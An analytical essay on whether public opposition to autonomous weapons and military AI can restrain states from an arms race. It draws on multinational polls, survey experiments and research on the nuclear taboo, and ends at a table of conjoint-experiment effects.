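# Whether Domestic Public Opinion Can Restrain States from Racing on Military AI

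## The claim that citizens can slow a military AI race

Military AI covers the AI systems that armed forces build or use. The most disputed are autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons often cite public opinion. In citing it, they imply that citizens who object can hold their own government back from competing with other states to build them. In a 2020 Ipsos poll of 28 countries, more than three in five respondents opposed using such weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Human Rights Watch (2019) took an earlier round of the poll as a sign that the public increasingly expects governments to act. Amnesty International called the states that block a ban "totally out of step with public opinion" and pointed to majorities against the weapons in China, Russia and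 the United States.

The leading military powers have nevertheless kept building military AI. In November 2026 a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN forum in Geneva where states discuss autonomous weapons, ended without binding rules. ABC News (2026), in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, reported that the members extended their discussions to 2028, and that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the technology. The forum decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Nine days later two Pentagon officials signed a memo setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to reach its first operational capability by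 October 2027. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The memo shows a leading power reorganizing itself to adopt autonomous systems quickly, but it doesn't prove that the United States is fielding the kind of weapon Ipsos asked about, because the command also covers drones that people steer.

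This mismatch between polls and policy counts against the campaigners' claim but doesn't refute it. Restraint means forgoing, delaying or limiting a weapon that a state could have had. Testing the claim therefore means comparing what these states built with what they would have built if their citizens had not minded, which nobody can observe directly. Activists at the Geneva talks said that armed drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely deployed. Public unease may be part of the reason, but immature technology or commanders' reluctance to rely on machines they cannot control may explain it just as well.

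### What military AI covers

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) sorts military AI along two dimensions: whether a system takes a direct part in lethal force, and how much of the decision passes from a person to the machine. Software that searches satellite images for enemy supply routes ranks low on both. A program that proposes targets for air strikes is closer to killing but leaves the choice to an officer. A system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human involved ranks high on both. Only systems of this last kind are autonomous weapons, and Jungherr and colleagues treat them as an edge case among a much broader set of uses that includes logistics, cyber operations and decision support for commanders.

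An autonomous weapon picks its own targets. An ordinary armed drone may navigate, land or refuel by itself, but a person still decides what it hits. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons, gives the Israeli Harpy as an example of one. Once launched, the Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the source, and the people who launched it cannot call it off after it has found a match. The distinction between these weapons and ordinary drones has no legal standing yet. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of organizations campaigning for a ban, acknowledged in its report on 2025 that states still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapons system.

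Autonomous weapons are a narrow category of military AI, so a government could fully respect its citizens' objection to them and still compete hard in every other kind. American air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets, but they involved no autonomous weapons as long as a person approved each strike.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, each state builds up a capability mainly because its rival does or might. Some scholars also require the buildup to reach a certain scale. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which limits the term to rivals of roughly comparable strength whose military spending simultaneously grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent. American military AI fell far short of this standard, with one estimate putting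 the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

That figure is six years old, and American leaders plan as though a race were under way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has declared that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", though an article in Lawfare disputes that framing. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy for American "military AI dominance". A commentary from the Kroc Institute, a peace research center at the University of Notre Dame, questions whether the strategy is wise.

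Wallace's definition also requires that the growth come from competition between the militaries and not from domestic forces outside the rivalry. Objections at home might be enough to stop a build-up driven by contractors or ambitious generals, but when the cause is fear of a rival, leaders have a reason to carry on whatever their citizens think.

Political scientists explain that fear with the security dilemma. In the classic statement of the idea, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that where no authority stands above states, the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. If a state buys faster missiles purely out of caution, its neighbor cannot see the motive and buys missiles too, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. States with compatible goals can therefore end up in competition and even at war, as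 Glaser (1997) explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. Glaser adds that making a rival less secure may deter an attack, and does harm only through how the rival responds. Arming is sometimes the rational choice despite that response, and sometimes restraint or arms control would serve a state better. A public that demands restraint may therefore be asking for a policy that makes it safer, or for one that sacrifices some of its security.

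With AI, the dilemma could become a contest in speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went to "Terminators" that made decisions faster than its own human-machine teams, even if the decisions were bad. The obvious answer is to automate as well. Both sides would then give up some human control over escalation, and neither would gain an advantage. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares this with high-frequency trading, where competition in speed has contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so a domestic restraint such as public opinion looks attractive.

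### What opinion might restrain, and how

Citizens might hold back a weapon at four stages: research, including prototypes and testing; large-scale production; deployment to field units; and use against an enemy. Ipsos asked only about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war", in the wording Human Rights Watch (2021) published. Someone can oppose using a weapon in war and still want their country to research it, as insurance or a bargaining chip.

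An arms race takes place mostly during development and production, before weapons are used. The United States and the Soviet Union built enormous nuclear arsenals but never fired a nuclear weapon at each other, so strong restraint on use can coexist with almost none on production. Haste also does damage well before a war. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the American V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Military research is even harder for citizens to single out in AI, because most private investment in the technology has nothing to do with weapons.

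Voters can punish a leader at an election for pursuing a military AI program, provided that they know about the program and another candidate offers a different policy. Leaders can also anticipate this punishment and avoid such programs. Anticipation may be the most powerful way that public opinion influences these decisions, but it is certainly the hardest to document, because the usual result is that nobody proposes the program.

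The last way citizens can exert pressure is through companies and campaigns. Employees, customers or investors can press a firm to refuse military work or attach conditions to it. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over limits the company wanted on military uses of its systems. Stop Killer Robots now approaches investors and banks as well as diplomats. Campaigners also base a legal argument on polls, citing the Martens Clause, which prohibits means of warfare contrary to the "dictates of public conscience". A small, committed group can make this kind of pressure work without majority support.

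Citizens can influence military AI policy more easily in some countries than in others. China's leaders face no competitive national election, and Russia's elections do not put its leadership at risk. In either country, majority opinion can influence policy only through the leaders' own caution, or through companies and campaigners who have far less freedom to act than their American counterparts.

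### The argument in five premises

Put together, the claim that citizens can slow a military AI race needs five things to be true.

1. Citizens object to the weapon. Majorities that recur across countries and question wordings would support this, especially if they extend to research and production. It would count against the premise if people disliked remote-controlled drones just as much, because then they would be objecting to war or to drones in general. *Algorithmic Aversion?* raises this worry about existing polls, which often give respondents no context.

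2. The objection holds when the weapon is useful or a rival has it. Some objections are contingent on the state of technology, such as the fear that a machine will hit the wrong people, and could fade as the machines improve. Others rest on principle, such as the belief that no machine should decide to kill. If opposition stays put when researchers describe a weapon as more accurate than the alternative, or say that an enemy already has it, people are treating the matter as a taboo, a prohibition they hold to whatever the costs and benefits. Large swings would show that the attitude is elastic and that the premise is weak.

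3. Citizens can see what their government builds and care enough to act. Most people encounter military AI only indirectly, as Jungherr and colleagues point out, and the outside of a drone reveals little about how much its software decides. Hegseth announced the new American command in a speech, but its timetable became public because a trade outlet obtained an internal memo. What matters here is salience, the weight an issue has when people vote, protest or buy, as distinct from what they answer when asked. Protests, lost votes or boycotts over particular programs would be evidence for the premise. Strong opinions in surveys combined with silence everywhere else would be evidence against it.

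4. Leaders change course because of it. Showing the "because" is difficult. Opinion and policy can match when citizens take their views from politicians and officers, a signal that political scientists call an elite cue, or when both react to the same event. The most persuasive support would be a program that leaders cut while their own records show them worrying about the public, or an experiment in which politicians shift after learning what voters think. Programs that roll on through years of visible opposition point the other way.

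5. Restraint in one state is matched by its rivals or survives without a match. Jervis argued that cooperation is likelier when being exploited costs little and each side expects the other to cooperate, and the payoffs of an AI race may or may not meet those conditions. Rivals that halt comparable programs would support the premise, as would a state that keeps its limits for years while a rival builds. A state that abandons its limits once it learns of a rival's program would undercut it.

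Fear of a rival can undermine this argument in two places, by changing what citizens want and by changing what leaders think they can safely concede. The argument as a whole is also less likely to hold than any single premise. If each of the five premises had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole argument would hold about 17 percent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). These numbers are only illustrative, and a premise can partly fail without defeating the claim, since opposition that only delays a program by a few years still slows the race. Pressure on companies also changes the fourth premise, because executives rather than ministers must then yield.

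### What polls and survey experiments can show

A well-run poll shows how many people hold a view but is a poor guide to why they hold it. Jungherr and colleagues, for instance, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found, contrary to their own expectation, that those who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use. These respondents may have feared falling behind a rival, or they may simply have regarded AI as powerful. The survey could not separate the two explanations because it was taken at a single moment.

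A survey experiment can show whether particular facts change public support for a weapon. Researchers write several versions of a scenario and randomly assign one to each respondent. With enough respondents, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the text. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents and chose whether the commander should send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The five versions varied the risk that each drone would misidentify its target and who would bear responsibility for civilian deaths. If, hypothetically, 30 percent chose the autonomous drone in one version and 50 percent in another, the change in the text would have moved support by 20 percentage points.

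Experiments are the better test of whether an objection holds under pressure, and polls are the better guide to how widespread it is. Both record what people say about a hypothetical situation. Respondents risk nothing by their answers, and the scenario may present as fact an error rate that, in real politics, the army would claim and critics would dispute. When applied to ordinary citizens, neither method shows whether anyone would change their vote over the issue or whether a minister would notice. To find that out, researchers have to study elections, politicians and the records of past weapons programs.

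## What polls find about autonomous weapons

Polls support the premise that citizens object to autonomous weapons, at least to their use. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans about the weapons through the polling company YouGov. Carpenter reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that 55 percent opposed them, most of these strongly, while 26 percent were at least somewhat in favor and 18 percent were not sure. In response to a second question, 53 percent backed the campaign for a ban, which was then new.

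Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Supporters of autonomous weapons mostly wanted to keep American troops out of danger, according to an article Carpenter wrote for Good Authority. Most opponents of the weapons gave moral reasons, such as that killing requires a conscience, which machines lack. Very few mentioned a robot uprising. These comments are good evidence against the suggestion, made by opponents of a ban, that public unease was a product of hype. They are weaker evidence about the undecided, many of whom wrote that they knew too little but would lean toward caution. Carpenter took this as a reservation about the weapons, but it may equally mean that a good argument could persuade them.

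Ipsos has since asked people in many countries the same question. It told them that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, explained that these differ from current drones, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* gives the results by country for the first wave, in January 2017. Human Rights Watch commissioned the next two waves for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Ipsos published them as *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

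| Wave | Sample | Opposed | In favor | Unsure | Most opposed | Most in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 11,500 people, about 25 countries | 56% | 24% | 19% | Russia 69%, Peru 67% | India 60%, China 47% |
| Late 2018 | 18,795 people, 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% | Turkey 78%, South Korea 74%, Hungary 74% | India 50%, Israel 41% |
| Late 2020 | 20,505 people, 28 countries | 61% | 21% | 17% | Sweden 76%, Turkey 73%, Hungary 70% | India 56% |

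In 2018, opponents of autonomous weapons made up 52 percent of respondents in the United States, 59 percent in Russia and 60 percent in China, the states most likely to race on military AI. In 2020, India was the only country polled where supporters outnumbered opponents. Two thirds of opponents that year said that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not kill, and 42 percent worried about technical failures. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in four countries in which some answers changed with the risk of hitting the wrong target.

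In September and October 2024, Ipsos ran a later wave, this time for Lex International, and surveyed 20,025 adults in 27 countries. Ipsos asked about developing the weapons as well as using them, which makes this wave more relevant to an arms race than the earlier ones. The announcement, Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), describes the method but gives no results, so it cannot be used to update the 2020 figures.

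### Whether opposition has grown

The country results are a reason for caution about the rise from 56 to 61 percent, which Ipsos treated as a gain in opposition. Between 2017 and late 2018, support fell in the countries that had been most in favor, from 60 to 50 percent in India, from 47 to 32 percent in China and from 34 to 24 percent in the United States. Opposition fell from 69 to 59 percent in Russia, which had been the most opposed country. When both ends of a ranking move toward the middle like this, chance is usually part of the reason, because a country at either end in one wave often owes some of its position to an unusual sample. Some of the shifts are too large to be due to chance alone, since Ipsos puts the uncertainty at 3.5 points either way for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. The list of countries also changed between the waves, and the makeup of the panels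 may have changed too.

Japan had a clearer change after 2018. Opposition there rose from 48 percent to 59 percent in 2020, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, while the share who were unsure fell from about 38 to 29 percent. Support barely moved, so almost all of the new opposition came from the undecided. A change in the sample accounts for a little of the rise, because Ipsos interviewed people up to age 64 in 2018 and up to 74 in 2020, and older people oppose the weapons more often. But even if the added group had made up a fifth of the Japanese sample and been 20 points more opposed than everyone else, it would have raised overall opposition by only 4 points.

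In the United States, opposition rose from 52 to 55 percent over the same two years, a change within the poll's uncertainty. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found a similar shift in academic surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Average support for autonomous weapons fell from 2.20 to 2.03 on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). Support in 2020 was higher, at 2.31, when the question specified a mission of high importance to national security. American opposition therefore probably grew slightly in those years. Both comparisons end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has brought autonomous drones into the news.

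### Six military uses in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues provide the most useful recent evidence, because they asked about autonomous weapons alongside other kinds of military AI. For their survey, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three involve no direct killing: analyzing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three are identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and operating a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

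The autonomous defense system received the lowest average rating in every country. The table shows its ratings alongside those for two of the other uses. It also shows how strongly respondents agreed, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

| Country | Satellite analysis | Finding air-strike targets | Autonomous defense system | "Machines should never" decide |
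|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Respondents objected less to AI that helps people kill than to AI that kills without them. Americans rated software that finds air-strike targets at 4.85 and software that suggests attacks during combat at 4.83, but rated the autonomous system at 4.31. A public with these views would not try to restrict most military AI.

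Respondents did not generally reject even the autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues write that every use scored above the midpoint of their scale in every country. They give the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The British rating of the autonomous system, at 3.89, is the only one that falls below 4. Respondents also disagreed a good deal with one another. American ratings of the autonomous system had a standard deviation of almost 2 points, which means that many people gave ratings near each end of the scale.

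The item's wording probably made the autonomous system look better than the weapons that campaigners have in mind. The item describes a "defence system", so people may picture something that shoots down incoming attackers rather than a drone that hunts for victims. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that answers would be more closely tied to moral objections if the item described an offensive system. Such a system would presumably also score lower, but they did not test one.

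If respondents were thinking of defense, that may also explain why the same people agreed so strongly that machines should never decide about life and death. They might think that officers who switch on a defense system remain in control of it. Alternatively, some respondents may agree with whatever statement they are shown. In Taiwan, average agreement was 5.31 with the view that the country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states, and 5.48 with the view that military force is never justified. High agreement with a moral principle is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that people would insist on it.

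The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by bringing economic growth or helping governments manage crises. Jungherr and colleagues compared people who were alike in age, sex, education and the other attitudes they measured. Those one standard deviation (about 1.4 points) more convinced of AI's benefits rated the six uses 0.63 points higher on average, and the autonomous system alone 0.74 points higher. People one standard deviation more morally opposed to lethal autonomy rated that system only 0.17 points lower, and their average rating of the six uses was almost the same.

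A survey taken at one moment cannot establish that these links are causal. If they are, support for military AI could rise simply because people come to like the AI they use at home and at work. Horowitz and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this would extend to weapons. They found that Americans with more experience and knowledge of AI were more favorable to self-driving cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defense, but not to autonomous weapons. The two results do not contradict each other, however, because knowing about AI is different from thinking it is good for society.

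Only about 5 percent of the variation in support for the six uses was between countries, and the rest was between people within the same country. The published averages and standard deviations imply roughly the same split for the autonomous system alone. This is moderately encouraging for avoiding an arms race, since an American government that held back would not face a Chinese public with entirely different views from Americans'. But China and Taiwan were also the most accepting of the autonomous system, so the nine publics share something closer to wary acceptance than to refusal. The ranking of countries is only approximate, because Jungherr and colleagues' statistical tests of whether people in different countries use the scale in the same way gave borderline results.

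### Research without deployment

Human Rights Watch presented the 2018 Ipsos results as opposition to "the development" of autonomous weapons, although Ipsos had asked only about using them in war. An American poll from 2026 shows that attitudes toward developing these weapons and using them in war can differ widely.

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) polled 1,976 American adults on February 25, 2026, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. It found that 49 percent wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, 21 percent wanted it to develop and deploy them, and 13 percent opposed any research.

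Seventy percent accepted research, and only 13 percent took the position that would stop a race at its start. A separate question asked whether the country should research and develop the weapons, even without deploying them, to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it, and 71 percent agreed. That wording gives respondents a reason to say yes, but it probably did not create the majority, since nearly as many accepted research in the question about deployment. On the deployment question, "research but not deploy" was the most common answer among both Democrats (54 percent) and Republicans (44 percent).

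If the American and Chinese governments both did exactly what that 49 percent wants, each could still design autonomous weapons, train the software and test prototypes, as long as it stopped before giving them to its troops. Neither could be sure that the other would stop, so the security dilemma would still apply, and the two could race without either defying its public.

A ban on deployment would still keep the weapons out of a crisis, where a malfunction could start a war, and deny both armies experience in operating them. But with AI, the step from development to deployment may be short, since a drone that already finds its own targets and waits for a person to approve each strike might need only a software change to strike without approval. The poll also didn't cover large-scale production, so it doesn't show whether people who chose "research but not deploy" would accept thousands of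 finished drones in a warehouse.

Questions about human control drew larger majorities than questions about weapons programs. In the ITIF poll, 79 percent wanted a person always to make the final decision to use lethal force. Morning Consult surveyed another 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards. *New Poll* (Rocco 2026) reported that 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI.

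The ITIF wording is much stricter than the March wording. It would rule out any weapon that picks its own targets, while an army could launch such a weapon and claim to meet the March wording because a commander had judged the launch right. Both versions drew about the same support, which suggests that respondents were endorsing a general idea of human control rather than a precise rule. A government could fairly easily adopt a policy that fits this idea but disappoints many of the people who endorsed it.

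### How much weight the answers can bear

Small changes in a question can make public opinion look different. In early 2026, Americans on average rated an autonomous defense system as slightly more appropriate than inappropriate. In the ITIF poll during the same weeks, only 21 percent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, and 54 percent were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. The defense system's stated purpose was to destroy an enemy on a battlefield. The ITIF questions gave no such purpose and presented the weapons as something to worry about or decide on.

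The ranking of countries also changes between surveys. Spain was among the most opposed countries in the 2017 Ipsos wave, and in 2018, 65 percent of Spaniards were opposed, compared with 54 percent of the British. In 2026 the British were the least accepting of the autonomous system, while Spaniards' acceptance was well above the middle of the scale. Spanish opinion may have softened after years of war in Ukraine, but the two surveys also asked about different things. Researchers would have to repeat the old question to separate these explanations.

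Poll sponsors choose both the questions and the results they publicize. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reported that 75 percent of those "with a firm opinion" opposed the weapons, a figure that excludes the 17 percent who were unsure. In October 2019 the same campaign had YouGov ask people in ten European countries whether their country should work toward an international ban, and 73 percent said yes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). In the six of those countries that Ipsos had polled a year earlier, opposition to using the weapons averaged about 67 percent. The polling companies, dates and countries differ, so the 6-point gap proves little. Still, a ban that binds every state is easier to support than restraint by one's own country alone, and only the YouGov question asked about such a ban.

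ITIF and Americans for Responsible Innovation are different kinds of organization from Human Rights Watch, and their polls also found that large majorities want people to control lethal force. This suggests that campaigners did not manufacture the opposition. The sponsors influenced the results more through what they left out of their questions. The Ipsos question mentioned the United Nations and moral implications but not soldiers' lives or a rival's weapons, both of which would come up immediately in a political debate.

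Many respondents have also given the subject little thought. In the 2020 Ipsos wave, 30 percent of the French and 29 percent of the Japanese were unsure. Five years later, Jungherr and colleagues let people answer "cannot assess", and 28.5 percent of their French sample chose it for all six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. Across the nine countries, people who rated nothing were more likely to be older, female and less educated, and to object in principle to lethal autonomy. The average ratings leave them out and so may understate unease, though the unease they miss is that of people who did not feel able to judge. Among Americans polled for ITIF, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which partly concerned autonomous weapons and was in the news that week.

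Opinion may shift in either direction once such people start paying attention, and differences between age groups don't clearly indicate which. In 2020, 54 percent of people under 35 opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 69 percent of those aged 50 to 74. If today's young people keep their views, opposition will shrink as they replace their elders. But in the 2026 survey, older people were slightly more favorable to the six military uses than younger people with similar attitudes.

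Online polls are less representative in poorer countries. Ipsos recruits respondents from panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, and it warns that its samples in ten countries, including China, India, Russia and Turkey, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The Indian majority in favor of autonomous weapons comes from a sample of about 500 such people. This bias does not necessarily increase support, since Turkey's samples were equally unrepresentative but among the most opposed of any country's.

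In authoritarian states, some respondents may also worry about who will see their answers. Chinese respondents rated their own country's responsibility in world affairs at 6.17 out of 7, while Americans rated theirs at 4.64. Patriotism or caution about criticizing the government could explain that gap. Sixty percent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons in 2018, so they evidently do not approve of every weapon. Even so, a government that can shape the news and punish dissent can also influence the public opinion that is supposed to restrain it.

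Researchers know most about the American public, which is the easiest to survey. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that 28 percent covered the United States and 8 percent China. The newest data leave out several states with large stakes in autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Russia, Ukraine, Israel, India, South Korea or Turkey, and Ipsos polled Russians in its three earlier waves but not in 2024.

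## What nuclear weapon experiments show about moral limits

Many opponents of autonomous weapons say that machines should not kill. A moral objection like this may be a taboo, or it may give way when the weapon promises to save soldiers or win a battle. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for objections to nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear taboo thesis

In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. Yet no state has used one in war since 1945. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) attributes this partly to a taboo, which she defines as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first.

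The taboo in this sense is the belief that first use is wrong, and it is thought to have produced the long record of non-use. People who hold this belief expect terrible consequences if anyone acts against it. To them, a small nuclear weapon fired at a battlefield violates the taboo just as a large bomb dropped on a city does. The usual explanation for non-use is fear of retaliation. Tannenwald accepts this in part but told SGI Quarterly that it is insufficient, because states also held back where deterrence was not operating.

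Tannenwald treats public opinion as evidence that the nuclear taboo exists, alongside diplomatic statements and the private moral concerns of decision makers. She also argues that citizens helped create the taboo. A worldwide antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons pressed for arms control and a ban on use. The American government resisted for years because it relied on nuclear weapons for its security and claimed the right to use them. But a tentative taboo had emerged before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s, so Tannenwald concludes that the balance of power cannot fully explain it.

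Most of this pressure came from organized campaigners, who may have been more committed than the majority. A taboo could also survive among officials after most citizens stopped sharing it. Surveys of the public therefore test only part of Tannenwald's thesis, but that part matters most for the claim that ordinary citizens restrain their governments.

### Experiments with a reason to use the bomb

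In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to consider a strike on a target linked to al Qaeda. The military could use nuclear or conventional weapons, and the researchers varied how likely each was to destroy the target. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those were more likely to succeed. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and that people's answers depend largely on how militarily useful they think the weapons would be.

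Even people who opposed a nuclear strike seemed to do so mainly for a practical reason. They feared it would set a precedent and lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fear can restrain a government, but only while people believe their country's restraint influences its rivals.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested how many foreign civilians Americans would be willing to kill. They wanted to recreate the 1945 choice between bombing Japan and invading it. According to Stanford News (2017), in July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or order a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. The strike would kill 100,000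 civilians in one version of the story and 2 million in another.

In a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan said that 60 percent of respondents approved of the strike that killed 100,000 people, and almost 60 percent approved of the one that killed 2 million. The public was therefore almost as willing to accept 100 Iranian civilian deaths for each American soldier saved as it was to accept five.

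These answers clearly do not fit a taboo. They also do not fit a careful weighing of everyone's lives, because killing twenty times as many people should then have reduced support for the strike. Most respondents apparently put American soldiers and victory first and gave foreign deaths little weight. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, drew a discouraging lesson for anyone who expects the public to constrain a president. But approving of a decision is easier than making it, so some of the 60 percent may have been willing to back a president at war without wanting the strike themselves.

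### How the scenarios shape the answers

One reply to these experiments is that people can reason morally and still support a nuclear strike. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) cites Rathbun and Stein (2020) for the view that people interpret information about a weapon's effects through their own values. Some moral beliefs can favor using the bomb, such as the belief that a government owes protection to its own soldiers first, or that an aggressor deserves punishment. The reply fairly corrects the idea that support for a strike must be amoral, but it does not help the case for public restraint, because a moral belief restrains a government only if it counts against the weapon.

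Charli Carpenter, who ran the 2013 poll on autonomous weapons, and Alexander Montgomery made a different objection, to how the questions were designed. They repeated the Iran study, in which a conventional or nuclear attack on a city might end a bloody ground war, according to an article in Iran Daily. In a later article with Alexandria Nylen, they argued that such experiments prime Americans for war crimes. According to *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), this work concluded that aversion to nuclear weapons reflects a norm that protects civilians, and that mentioning the law may change how many people support a strike.

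Asking directly about the law produces very different answers. In a survey by Carpenter's Human Security Lab, published by UMass Amherst, 83 percent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a civilian-populated area. The survey question included no reason to break that rule, while the Iran story included a powerful one without mentioning the rule. In a real crisis people would hear both, so neither figure is a good forecast.

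The lab also found that 21 percent of Americans would never allow nuclear use, while 47 percent would allow it only in "limited and extreme circumstances". Carpenter took these answers as a sign that the taboo may be getting stronger. The 21 percent figure probably understates how many people hold the taboo as Tannenwald defines it, since her definition covers only first use. UMass Amherst reported that 62 percent of the respondents who wanted limits supported using nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans.

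*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans on three psychological mechanisms, which increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. The affect heuristic leads people to judge an option by the feelings it arouses. Psychic numbing makes each additional death matter less to people as the total grows, which could explain why strikes that killed 2 million people drew about as much approval as strikes that killed 100,000. Comparative evaluation makes an option look better when it appears beside a bad alternative. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose.

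Support can also fall when people learn more about what the weapon does. In *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, the antiwar group World BEYOND War describes research by Koch and Wells, who argue that people cannot imagine the consequences of a nuclear attack without vivid information about them.

Similar effects would shape a real debate, however, so subtracting them would not reveal the public's true opinion. A president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon would also call it the lesser evil and emphasize the soldiers it would save. Opponents would show pictures of burned children. Party loyalty would matter too, and most experiments leave it out. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticized earlier studies for using invented scenarios without real political stakes, and built their own experiment around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before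 the 2016 election. Scenarios that inflate support may therefore resemble a real debate in which only one side is heard.

### Comparing weapons with deaths held equal

Allison and colleagues found much stronger aversion to nuclear weapons when they asked about several kinds of weapon at once. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults, using quotas to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the American military was considering a strike on a factory making weapons for enemy warships.

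The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people compare options that combine randomly chosen features. The options were military strikes that varied in the country attacked, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated all twenty from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate each one's separate effect on approval.

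| Change to the strike | Effect on approval (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 percent | +0.18 |
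| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

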